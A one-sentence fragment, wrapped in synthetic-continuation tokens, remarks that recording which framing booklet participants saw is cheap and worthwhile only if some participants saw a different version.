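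Recording the frame is cheap, since the organisers already have the booklet, but the record helps only if some people saw a different one.
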